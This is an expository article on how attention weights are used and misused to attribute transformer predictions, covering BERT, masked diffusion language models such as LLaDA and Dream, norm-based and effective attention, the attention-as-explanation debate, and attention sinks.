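# Attention-based attribution in bidirectional transformers and diffusion language models

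## How attention moves information between positions, with and without a causal mask

Attention-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. For each position in a text, a transformer computes attention weights that determine how much information the position receives from each of the others. These weights are easy to extract and seem to show where a prediction came from, so researchers often use them to say which words led to an output.

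How far the weights support that reading depends partly on which positions the model's design allows each position to attend to. In ordinary chatbots, a position can attend only to itself and the text before it. In BERT, an encoder Google released in 2018, a position can attend to the text on both sides. The same is true of many diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over many steps. Most of the evidence about attention in diffusion language models comes from two fairly small open models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and may not carry over to larger ones.

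### From tokens to attention weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. "The bank approved loans" has four tokens, and so four positions and four vectors. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets the positions exchange information, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. Only the attention step can move information from one position to another, which is why people who want to trace a prediction to its sources study it.

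The attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. From the vector at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value. The query of position i and the key of position j together determine how much i takes from j, and the value of j is what i then receives. The weight is

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

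where d is the number of entries in a query or key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one.

In the attention matrix, the row index i marks the position that receives information, and the column index j marks the source. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi et al., 2025) uses the same convention. Row i shows where position i got its information, and column j shows which positions received information from j. Each row sums to one, but columns have no fixed sum, and a few positions, called attention sinks, receive a large share of the attention from almost all positions.

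The head then adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and the layer adds the result from all its heads to the vector that was already there:

$$h_i' = h_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Here h_i is the vector at position i before the attention step, and W_O is a learned matrix, one per head, that converts the head's output into a vector that can be added to h_i. The formula omits the rescaling of vectors that real models also do. The h_i term on the right is the residual connection, which carries the position's own vector past the layer unchanged, so attention only adds to it. Information can also move between positions over several layers. If "approved" attends to "bank" in one layer and "loans" attends to "approved" in the next, some information about "bank" can reach "loans" even where the direct attention weight between them is zero. Such a chain of attention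 steps, one per layer, is called a route. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at a position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

LLaDA-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a single pass produces 1,024 attention matrices. A diffusion model makes many passes per answer. With 256 passes, a setting LLaDA's developers used in tests, the model produces more than 260,000 matrices. Anyone designing an attribution method has to decide which of these to keep and how to combine them.

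### The causal mask and bidirectional attention

A causal mask removes every score for which j comes after i, before the softmax does its work. The weight on a later position is then exactly zero. For the example sentence, with a dot wherever the row position may read the column position, the causal mask looks like this:

| Causal mask: i reads ↓, from j → | The | bank | approved | loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
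| The | ● | | | |
| bank | ● | ● | | |
| approved | ● | ● | ● | |
| loans | ● | ● | ● | ● |

Bidirectional attention has no empty cells:

| Bidirectional: i reads ↓, from j → | The | bank | approved | loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| bank | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| approved | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| loans | ● | ● | ● | ● |

For n positions, the causal mask permits n(n+1)/2 reads and bidirectional attention permits n², which is 10 and 16 for the four tokens here. Removing reads also changes the weights of those that remain. Suppose that in some head the position "bank" has scores of 0, 1, 2 and 2 for the four tokens in order. With bidirectional attention, the softmax gives weights of about 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.40, so "bank" takes most of its information from "approved loans", the words that show it means a lender and not a riverside. The causal mask leaves only the first two scores,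 whose weights become 0.27 and 0.73. The weight of "bank" on itself therefore rises from 0.15 to 0.73, although no query or key has changed. Under a causal mask, the first token gives itself a weight of 1 in every head of every layer, whatever the token is.

Left-to-right models need the causal mask because they are trained to predict the next token at every position of a text at once. Without the mask, each position could attend to the very token it is meant to predict. The mask also lets the model store the keys and values of earlier positions and reuse them as the text grows, because those positions never depend on later ones. *Block Diffusion* (Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) lists the loss of this reuse among the main drawbacks of fully bidirectional diffusion models.

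Attribution in an autoregressive model can use attention rows that are computed once per position and don't change as later tokens are added. In a bidirectional model, one new token anywhere in the text can change every row of every attention matrix.

### From BERT to masked diffusion

The word "mask" has two unrelated meanings in this field. It can refer to the rule that sets which positions can attend to which, or to a placeholder token, written [MASK], that stands in for a missing word.

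BERT's training replaced a fixed share of the tokens in a text and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. In "The [MASK] approved loans", the useful clues are mostly to the right of the mask. The model can attend in both directions without seeing the answer because the original token is no longer in the input.

Masked diffusion turns this exercise into a way of writing text, and the main change in training is that the share of missing tokens varies. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, introduced LLaDA, a transformer without a causal mask. For each training text they draw a number t at random between 0 and 1, mask each token independently with probability t, and minimise

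$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,:\,x_t^i = \text{[MASK]}} \log p(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

where x₀ is the original text and x_t the partly masked one. The sum runs over masked positions only. The factor 1/t evens out the scale: a text of 100 tokens has about ten gaps at t = 0.1 and ninety at t = 0.9, and dividing by t brings both to the size of the full hundred. This loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, so training fits a model of whole texts. And because t covers the full range, the model practises on everything from a single gap to a page of nothing but gaps.

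To generate an answer, LLaDA starts with the prompt followed by a row of [MASK] tokens. In each denoising step, the model runs once and predicts a token for every masked position. The decoder keeps some of these predictions and resets the rest to [MASK]. The kept tokens become ordinary input for the next step, and the process repeats until no masks remain. With 512 positions and 256 steps, the decoder keeps two new tokens per step on average.

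In theory, the choice of which predictions to commit should be random. But the base model does better when it keeps the predictions to which it gives the highest probability. When Nie and colleagues made that change, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 52.3% to 64.7%.

Predicting all gaps at once can produce tokens that don't fit together, because the model computes a separate probability distribution for each masked position without information about which tokens the decoder will pick elsewhere in the same step. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, give the example "The capital of [MASK] is [MASK]", where "France" may be likely in the first gap and "London" in the second. Each is plausible alone, but committing both produces a false sentence. If the decoder commits only one and runs another step, the model can adjust its prediction for the other.

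In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model from Alibaba, and continued training with the masked diffusion loss on 580 billion tokens. The resulting model, Dream-7B, still predicts each token from the vector one position earlier, as Qwen2.5-7B does, which complicates attribution. Some of its attention patterns may also be left over from training with the causal mask, so a difference between Dream and LLaDA is not necessarily evidence about diffusion.

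Most language models are still autoregressive, as Dieleman (2026) notes in *Continuous diffusion language models*. The diffusion models of 2026 include Gemini Diffusion, Mercury, Seed Diffusion, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, the LLaDA family and Google DeepMind's open-weight DiffusionGemma, all of which appear in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). Inception has since launched a third version of Mercury, according to TecnoAndroid's *Mercury 3, Inception promette un LLM fino a 8 volte più veloce*.

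Not all diffusion language models use [MASK] tokens. DiffusionGemma starts from random words and can revise any of them until it finishes the current stretch of text, so the term "committing a token" applies to it only loosely. Other models add noise to vectors instead of words. Dieleman says this approach nearly disappeared after 2023 and is now coming back.

### Writing in blocks is not the same as reading in blocks

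Many diffusion models generate text in blocks from left to right, using diffusion within each block. This description covers three arrangements, and the differences between them matter a great deal when studying attention.

LLaDA's blocks determine only the order in which tokens are decoded, and attention stays fully bidirectional. The instruction-tuned model was trained on answers padded with end-of-text tokens, and when the decoder always committed the most confident predictions, the output contained far too many of these tokens. GSM8K accuracy fell to 12.9%. Splitting the 512 positions into blocks of 32 and finishing each block before starting the next raised accuracy to 73.8%. While LLaDA fills the first block, positions in that block can still attend to the [MASK] tokens in the other fifteen, and once a later block contains text, positions in earlier blocks can attend to that too.

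Arriola and colleagues changed the attention itself, using a block-causal mask that lets a position in block b attend to everything in blocks 1 to b and nothing after. With the example sentence cut into two blocks of two, "The" and "bank" can attend to each other but not to the rest, while "approved" and "loans" can attend to all four tokens. A block size of one gives the ordinary causal mask, and a single block covering the whole text gives bidirectional attention. The term "block diffusion" can be confusing because Rulli and colleagues use it for LLaDA's decoding and cite Arriola's work for it, though LLaDA has no such mask.

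A third arrangement keeps bidirectional attention only for the block in progress. *DiCALM* (2026), a method for converting autoregressive models into diffusion models, applies a causal mask to everything before the current block. DiffusionGemma does much the same with blocks of 256 tokens. When a block is complete, the model processes it again under a causal mask and stores the resulting keys and values for later blocks. A token in such a model has two sets of attention weights, a bidirectional set from when the model was generating it and a causal set from when it became context, so researchers reporting an attribution have to specify which set they used.

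*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all large diffusion language models now factorise text into blocks, usually of 4 to 32 tokens. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a successor to LLaDA, iLLaDA, trained with fully bidirectional attention. Its base version averaged 63.9 on a set of benchmarks, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. Findings from LLaDA-8B probably transfer best to fully bidirectional models like iLLaDA and to reads within a block. Some of the reads LLaDA makes across longer spans of text are impossible between blocks in block-based models.

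### Measuring influence by intervention

An attribution scores each source position by its contribution to an output. Checking these scores requires a measurement that does not rely on attention. The usual choice is influence, which is how much the prediction at one position changes when the content of another position is changed. There are three common ways to change the content.

One way to test whether a prediction relies on a position is to replace the visible token there with a different one. In "The bank approved [MASK]", replacing "bank" with "doctor" should shift probability from "loans" towards something like "treatment". The result depends on the replacement, and "lender" might hardly change the prediction even if the model relies heavily on that position.

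Another option is to replace the token with [MASK]. This suits masked diffusion models, which are trained on inputs with any number of masks in any position, much better than autoregressive models, which normally have no such token. Instruction tuning may weaken this advantage. Nie and colleagues masked only the answer when they fine-tuned LLaDA, so the tuned model has not seen masks in the prompt since pre-training. For iLLaDA, they masked prompts too. Masking can also understate a token's influence, because the prediction may barely change if the surrounding words make the missing one obvious.

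The third intervention does the opposite and reveals a token at a masked position. Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, use it to define how strongly masked position i depends on masked position j. They draw a token for j from the model's own prediction, insert it, measure how much the prediction at i changes, and average over the possible draws. As in attention, the index of the affected position comes first. Computing this exactly takes a lot of compute, since the number of extra passes grows with the number of masked positions.

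Their example is "1 + [MASK] = [MASK]". Suppose, for simplicity, that the model gives the first gap a 50% chance each of "2" and "3", and the second gap a 50% chance each of "3" and "4". Revealing "2" in the first gap raises the probability of "3" in the second from 50% to certain, and revealing "3" does the same for "4". A decoder that fills both gaps in one step gets the sum wrong half the time.

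Putting a number on such comparisons takes three standard measures:

- **Total variation distance** is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions, ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap); in the sum above it is 0.5.
- **Kullback–Leibler divergence**, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), is zero for identical distributions, has no upper limit, and changes if P and Q swap places.
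- **Spearman correlation** compares two rankings, such as positions ordered by attention and by influence, and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (the same order).

These tools can test attention on the two questions people most often use it to answer. Someone checking a model's answer wants to know which visible tokens drove a prediction, and can replace or hide the tokens with the highest attention scores to see whether the prediction changes. Someone building a faster decoder wants to know which masked positions depend on one another, to avoid committing them in the same step, and can reveal the token at one position to see whether the prediction at another changes.

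## What a single attention weight does and does not measure

How much position j changes the vector at position i depends on the attention weight A_ij and also on the value vector that the head takes from j, which may be long or short. Moving the matrix W_O inside the sum shows both factors:

$$\text{output of one head at } i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, f(h_j), \qquad f(h_j) = W_O v_j$$

The transformed value vector f(h_j) is what the head would add at i if all of i's attention went to j. The contribution of j is A_ij f(h_j), which has norm A_ij ‖f(h_j)‖.

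Suppose a head gives position 1 a weight of 0.8 and position 2 a weight of 0.2, and their transformed value vectors have norms of 0.1 and 2.0. The contributions then have norms of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40. Position 1 has four times the weight of position 2, but its contribution is only a fifth as large. The same problem affects comparisons between heads. A weight of 0.5 changes the vector at i far more in a head with long transformed vectors than in a head with short ones, so averaging weights over heads mixes quantities on different scales.

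This algebra holds for every transformer, with or without a causal mask. Whether it matters in practice depends on how much the norms vary and on whether they vary together with the weights.

### Norms and the [SEP] token in BERT

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured attention weights and the norms of the vectors they multiply, f(h_j), in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the norm of f(h_j) typically varied by about 22% around its mean, though in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. A variation of 22% would rarely reverse the ranking of two tokens with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2. But some of the tokens that get the most attention have small norms, and this does change the ranking.

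The main example is [SEP], a marker that BERT's input format puts at the end of each stretch of text. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) extracted the attention matrices for 1,000 Wikipedia segments and found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP]. The marker occurs twice in a segment of at most 128 tokens, so if attention were spread evenly, the two markers together would get about 1/64 of it. Reading the weights as importance would therefore imply that BERT builds its representations of most words mainly from a separator.

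Clark and colleagues suggested that heads use [SEP] as a "no-op", a place to put attention when there is nothing to fetch. Each row of attention weights sums to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. In one head in layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues also computed how the training loss responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the loss changes very little when that attention changes. They doubted that [SEP] gathers information about the whole segment for other positions to pick up, because it would then have to attend widely, and more than 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other [SEP].

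A head can give a token a large attention weight and still take almost nothing from it, because the token's transformed vector can have a small norm. For [SEP], Kobayashi and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of −0.69 between the weight and this norm, so the two largely cancel. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], the marker at the start of the input, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The special tokens and punctuation contributed little to the head's output.

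This result partly overlaps with the gradient result. The derivative of the loss with respect to A_ij is the dot product of the transformed vector f(h_j) with the gradient at the head's output, so a short f(h_j) tends to produce a small derivative.

BERT also seems to use norms to reduce the influence of common words. Rarer words tend to have longer transformed vectors (a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and norm), but a word's frequency has almost no relation to the attention it receives (0.06). A map of attention weights therefore doesn't show that the model filters ordinary words too.

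Kobayashi and colleagues also tested both measures on word alignment in a German-to-English translation model. They paired each English word with the German word that had the highest score, then compared the pairs with reference alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. The gain is modest, and matching words across languages is a different task from measuring influence on an output.

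Norms can also mislead, because two large contributions that point in opposite directions cancel, and their separate norms don't show this. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) raise this problem in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* and add that a few extreme vector entries can dominate the norm. Their method and several others also track contributions through all the layers, which is not possible from a single head's output alone.

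Attention weights can still be informative. Clark and colleagues found a head in which articles and other determiners attend most to their noun in 94.3% of cases, compared with 51.7% for a rule that always picks the next word. Another head links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed rule. These results are good evidence of which relation a head tracks, but they don't measure how much the model's answer would change if the attended word were different.

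### What a position holds after the first layers

An attention map labels column j with the input word at position j. This label is accurate in the first layer, but from the second layer on, the vector at j also contains information from other positions, so a head that attends to j receives a mixture.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated how much the vectors inside BERT-base mix information from different input tokens. For each vector, they computed how strongly it responds to small changes in each input token, and scaled the responses to sum to one. A position's own token had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

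The original word is still easy to recover. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input vectors, and the nearest token in the same sentence was the right one 93% of the time. These results are compatible because a vector can keep enough information to identify its word even when it depends mostly on other tokens. An attention map with word labels therefore shows fairly well which positions a head attended to, but it is a poor guide to the information the head took from them.

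The shares depend on using gradients as the measure, and later work suggests the mixing is milder. Ferrando and colleagues cite two 2021 studies which found that the residual connection outweighs attention in BERT, so each position keeps more of its own vector through a layer than attention weights alone suggest.

In a bidirectional model, the vector at an earlier position can already contain information from a later position that attends to it, which a causal mask would prevent. When "loans" attends to "bank" in a later layer, some of the information it receives may have come from "loans" itself in an earlier layer. The attention weight on "bank" then overstates how much "loans" depends on that word.

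*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) compares attention weights with the effect of blanking out each token in a six-layer encoder without a causal mask. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.69 in the first layer and between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output often doesn't determine its weights. Write the transformed value vectors of all n positions as the rows of a matrix T, and the weights of position i as a row vector a. The head's output at i is aT. The proof looks for a different set of weights with the same output:

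1. Each row of T comes from a value vector with d_v entries, 64 in BERT-base. At most d_v rows can therefore be independent of one another.
2. If n is larger than d_v, some rows are combinations of others, and there is a non-zero vector ã with ãT = 0. Adding ã to a leaves the output unchanged.
3. The new weights must still sum to one, so the entries of ã must sum to zero. That is one more condition, and it leaves at least n − d_v − 1 dimensions of choice.
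4. The new weights can't be negative. But the softmax makes every original weight greater than zero, so a small enough multiple of ã keeps them all positive.

When BERT-base processes a 128-token input, each row of each attention matrix could change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the head's output or, therefore, the prediction.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose a head attends to three positions whose transformed values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. The weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an output of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and the weights 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 give 0.10 + 0.90 = 1. The middle position has the largest weight in the first case and the smallest in the second, but this difference can't affect anything later in the model because the head's output is the same.

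The proof guarantees that alternative sets of weights exist, but not that they differ as much as in this example. Where nearly all the attention is on one position, the other weights are close to zero, which limits how much the weights can change. The attention weights also can't vary freely, because the model's queries and keys produce exactly one set for each input. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raises the related objection that the proof largely ignores the size of the key vectors, which limits the sets of weights a head can produce.

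Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which subtracts from each row of weights the part that T maps to zero. In BERT-base, it is the same as ordinary attention for sequences shorter than 64 tokens, and the two differ more as sequences get longer. When effective attention is applied to the Wikipedia data of Clark and colleagues, the peak at [SEP] in the middle layers disappears. Results from gradients, norms and effective attention therefore all indicate that attention to [SEP] contributes very little, though they all come from BERT-base and mostly from the same passages.

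Effective attention can be negative, so its values can't be read as shares. It also removes only the part of the weights that has no effect, leaving the differences in norm among the rest. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention weights is mistaken. They propose a variant, efficient attention, whose rows are probability distributions, and find that it plays a causal role in predictions that need context.

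### The dispute over attention as explanation

While some researchers were studying BERT, others were debating attention in older models, mostly bidirectional LSTMs. These recurrent networks read a text once forwards and once backwards and produce one vector per word. An attention layer then assigns each word a weight, and a classifier uses the weighted sum of the vectors. Unlike BERT, these models have only one attention layer, with a single head. "Bidirectional" here refers to the two reading passes, but as in BERT, each word's vector can contain information from both sides.

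In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested this on seven two-way classification tasks, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The agreement test compared the attention weights with gradients and with the change in output after deleting each word. It used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. On the classification tasks, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with deletion. When a simple encoder that processes each word separately replaced the LSTM, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the LSTM mixes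 information from different words into each vector.

Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights of trained models. Shuffling them at random often barely changed the prediction, even where one word had held most of the attention. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within 0.01. In a negative film review, the model had attended to "waste", but the search found weights that favoured "was" and gave almost the same output. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words are enough to decide the answer and moving attention away from them did change positive predictions.

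Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and reran the classifier on topic and review-rating tasks with five or ten classes.

Serrano and Smith found that removing the largest attention weight usually affected a model's output more than removing a random one. But in their recurrent models with attention over sentences, 84% to 90% of documents kept the same decision after either removal. They then removed weights one at a time until the decision changed, in descending order of either weight or gradient. In every model whose encoder combined information from neighbouring words or the whole text, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as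 the attention order did. In models without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. They argued that a model learns its attention together with its other parts, so weights inserted by hand for one text don't belong to any model that could have produced them. It is also unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result, since an average film review has 179 words and the output is a single number, and finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

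"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed attention by replacing the learned weights with equal ones. On a set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Swapping one set of weights for another on such a task proves little, because the model hardly uses them. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The paper also retrained the same model from different random starting points to measure how much attention normally varies, and for some kinds of text it varied a lot.

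In the most informative test, a simple network that sees each word in isolation was trained to combine the words using attention weights from elsewhere, such as an LSTM. If the LSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should not help the network.

| Source of the weights (F1 score) | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film sentences) | IMDb (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
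| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the LSTM's weights beat those the simple network learned itself, although by less than 0.02 on three of them. The weights in the last row come from a model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to copy the LSTM's predictions while attending as differently as possible. They were poor guides on every task except anemia.

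On the film reviews, the adversarial model scored 0.906, level with the original, even though its attention weights were clearly different. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that this should worry anyone looking for a single true explanation of a prediction. They found that attention is easy to manipulate, though less so than the text-by-text search had implied.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply also distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model actually computed. Attention may well provide plausible explanations, but testing this requires human judges. On faithfulness, they showed that trained weights carry real information about which words matter for a task. This does not establish that a word with twice the weight has twice the influence, or even that it has more influence. The low correlations between attention weights and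 the effects of deleting words, or gradients, are more direct evidence on that question, and the reply did not challenge them.

How much of this applies to transformers is partly a matter of judgment. In the LSTM classifiers, the only attention layer sits just before the output, so its weights directly control what the classifier receives. A weight in an early layer of BERT or LLaDA affects the output through many later layers, alongside a residual connection that bypasses attention. If weights are unreliable in the simpler model, there is little reason to expect a single weight in a transformer to be more reliable. The encouraging result from the simple network carries over less easily, because a transformer has no single set of attention weights to transfer.

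### What later work changed

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the papers on both sides aimed to produce a faithful score for each input word. Saliency methods, which score inputs by gradients, deletion or similar means, are designed for that purpose, so the paper asks why anyone should prefer attention. This is a strong practical argument when the aim is to explain one output, but a weaker one when the aim is to learn what a particular head does or to get a score without extra computation.

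*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews the debate and finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. Researchers have nonetheless moved on from raw weights in practice. For example, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FRUGALPROMPT*, decide which words to cut from a prompt using two successors to norm-based analysis that follow contributions through the whole network.

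Attention weights call for similar caution in newer language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines cases where a model is told not to use a certain word and uses it anyway. When the pull towards the word was strong, the model attended to the instruction almost equally in failures and successes. At the point of decision, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. The paper treats attention weights as a routing signal, which differs from a measure of the information a model uses.

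Those figures are averages over heads and layers, so a few heads could still have behaved differently when the model failed. Looking at more weights would only suggest which heads did. To find out whether those heads caused the failures, researchers would have to switch them off or alter their output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes the field as having moved towards such experiments, using attention maps to generate hypotheses.

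## Attention sinks and how they mislead attribution

BERT's [SEP] marker is an attention sink, and similar sinks appear in most transformers that use softmax attention. In a plot of the attention matrix, a sink appears as a bright column spanning almost every row, so readers who use the plot to judge which tokens are important will notice it first.

### Why softmax produces sinks

The "no-op" explanation that Clark and colleagues gave for [SEP] applies to any softmax head. If a head had no relevant position to attend to and spread its attention evenly, it would add the average of all the value vectors to the vector at position i. The head comes closest to switching off when it puts nearly all its attention on one position with a short value vector.

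*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax head must form an attention sink to solve one simple task. Each input begins with a start marker that has no content, and one later position holds a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start marker, and it must output zero everywhere else.

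To do this almost perfectly, a one-layer model must put nearly all its attention at non-trigger positions on the start marker. Suppose it instead gave an ordinary token substantial weight at one of those positions. The output there has to be close to zero, so that token's transformed value vector would have to be close to zero too. Changing the token would then barely affect the output at the trigger, but the correct average there depends on it. The theorem is weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees a sink in at least one layer, at one or more positions.

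The sink arises because attention weights must sum to one. Ran-Milo also constructed a model with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not require the weights to sum to one. This model solves the task exactly with no attention on the start marker at non-trigger positions. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found no sinks in actual language models with up to one billion parameters when sigmoid attention without normalisation replaced softmax.

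Some heads in large models behave much like the one in the proof. Ran-Milo describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker, and a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on code but, on Wikipedia text, attends to the first position.

A theorem about one task doesn't show that language models need sinks, and researchers disagree about what sinks do. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks keep the vectors at different positions from mixing too much across layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) that sinks bias some heads towards nearby words, and that design changes can suppress sinks without making a model worse at predicting text. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists several other explanations, including that a sink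 acts as a constant by adding nearly the same vector at every position. None of these explanations requires the sink to hold information about the text.

### Why a causal mask puts the sink at the first token

Softmax explains why a sink forms but not where. Under a causal mask, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to, and it can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that this combination makes it a natural anchor. If every text begins with the same start marker, then at each layer the vector at that position is also the same in every text, so heads can learn to rely on it.

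The causal mask also inflates the first column of the attention matrix, even in a head that attends equally to every position the mask allows. With four tokens, the first row puts a weight of 1 on the first token, the second row 1/2, the third 1/3 and the fourth 1/4. The first column therefore averages 0.52, while the other three average 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. With 100 tokens, the first receives 5.2% of all attention and the last 0.01%. Under bidirectional attention, the same head would give each token 1%.

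This kind of sink complicates attribution in a causal model, but it is manageable. It stays in one place, and when it sits on a fixed start marker, its vector can't carry any information about the rest of the text. An analyst can drop the first column and look at what remains.

Neither reason for choosing the first position applies to a bidirectional model, because every position is visible to all the others and can take in information from them.

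### Moving sinks in diffusion language models

Rulli and colleagues looked for sinks in the instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B and MMaDA-8B, a model for text and images that its developers trained from LLaDA-8B. For each head, layer and denoising step, they averaged the attention that position j receives from all n positions. They counted j as a sink if this average exceeded the average for the other positions by more than a threshold ε:

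$$\bar{A}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{ij}, \qquad \bar{A}_j > \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \bar{A}_k + \varepsilon$$

They set ε to 3, which can't be right as the formula stands. No weight exceeds 1, so no column average does either, and a threshold of 3 would rule out every position. The paper gives no unit, but two readings make sense:

- **Percentage points.** In a sequence of 64 tokens, where an even share is 1.6%, a sink would need more than about 4.5% of the attention.
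- **Column totals instead of averages.** An even share would then be a total of 1, and a sink would need a total of about 4, or 6.2% of the attention in a 64-token sequence.

Both readings fit the paper's report that the threshold excludes at least 96% of tokens in a 64-token sequence, which leaves two or three sinks. But with 512 positions, a sink would need 3.2% of the attention on the first reading and only 0.8% on the second, so anyone reusing the criterion has to determine which unit the threshold uses.

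All three models have sinks, but they behave differently across models. In LLaDA-8B, a sink often stays at one position for several steps and then disappears. Some last for a single step, such as one present at step 96 and gone at step 97. The largest sink tends to move right as the decoder completes successive blocks. Deeper layers have fewer sinks, usually one or two. In some heads of the deepest layers, the masked positions attend to one sink while the revealed tokens attend to another.

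In Dream-7B, sinks often start at the rightmost masked position and move left as the decoder commits tokens, whatever those tokens are. This movement is clearest in the early layers. Rulli and colleagues suggest that it comes from the autoregressive model used to initialize Dream, though they did not test this.

MMaDA-8B has few sinks, and they mostly stay where they first appear. It descends from LLaDA-8B and has the same kind of attention, so bidirectional attention evidently allows sinks to move but does not require it.

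### Attention floating and the tokens that become sinks

In *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe much the same movement, which they call "attention floating". They averaged the weights over all heads in a layer before looking for high columns. In the first layer, on one question that required combining several documents, the most-attended position was around 17 until step 14, then 34, and reached 46 after step 26. In the last layer, there were fewer high columns, and they were at other positions.

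The study also measured the share of attention that sinks absorb in each layer. In the autoregressive models Llama and Qwen, the start marker alone absorbs a very large share. In the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, all the sinks together absorb less.

Dai and colleagues link floating to how well diffusion models use retrieved passages supplied with a question. Adding these passages raised LLaDA's average score on five datasets by 25.7 points and Dream's by 13.2, compared with 7.4 for Llama and 9.6 for Qwen. These gains are weak evidence about attention, because the models also differ in training and LLaDA had the lowest score without the passages.

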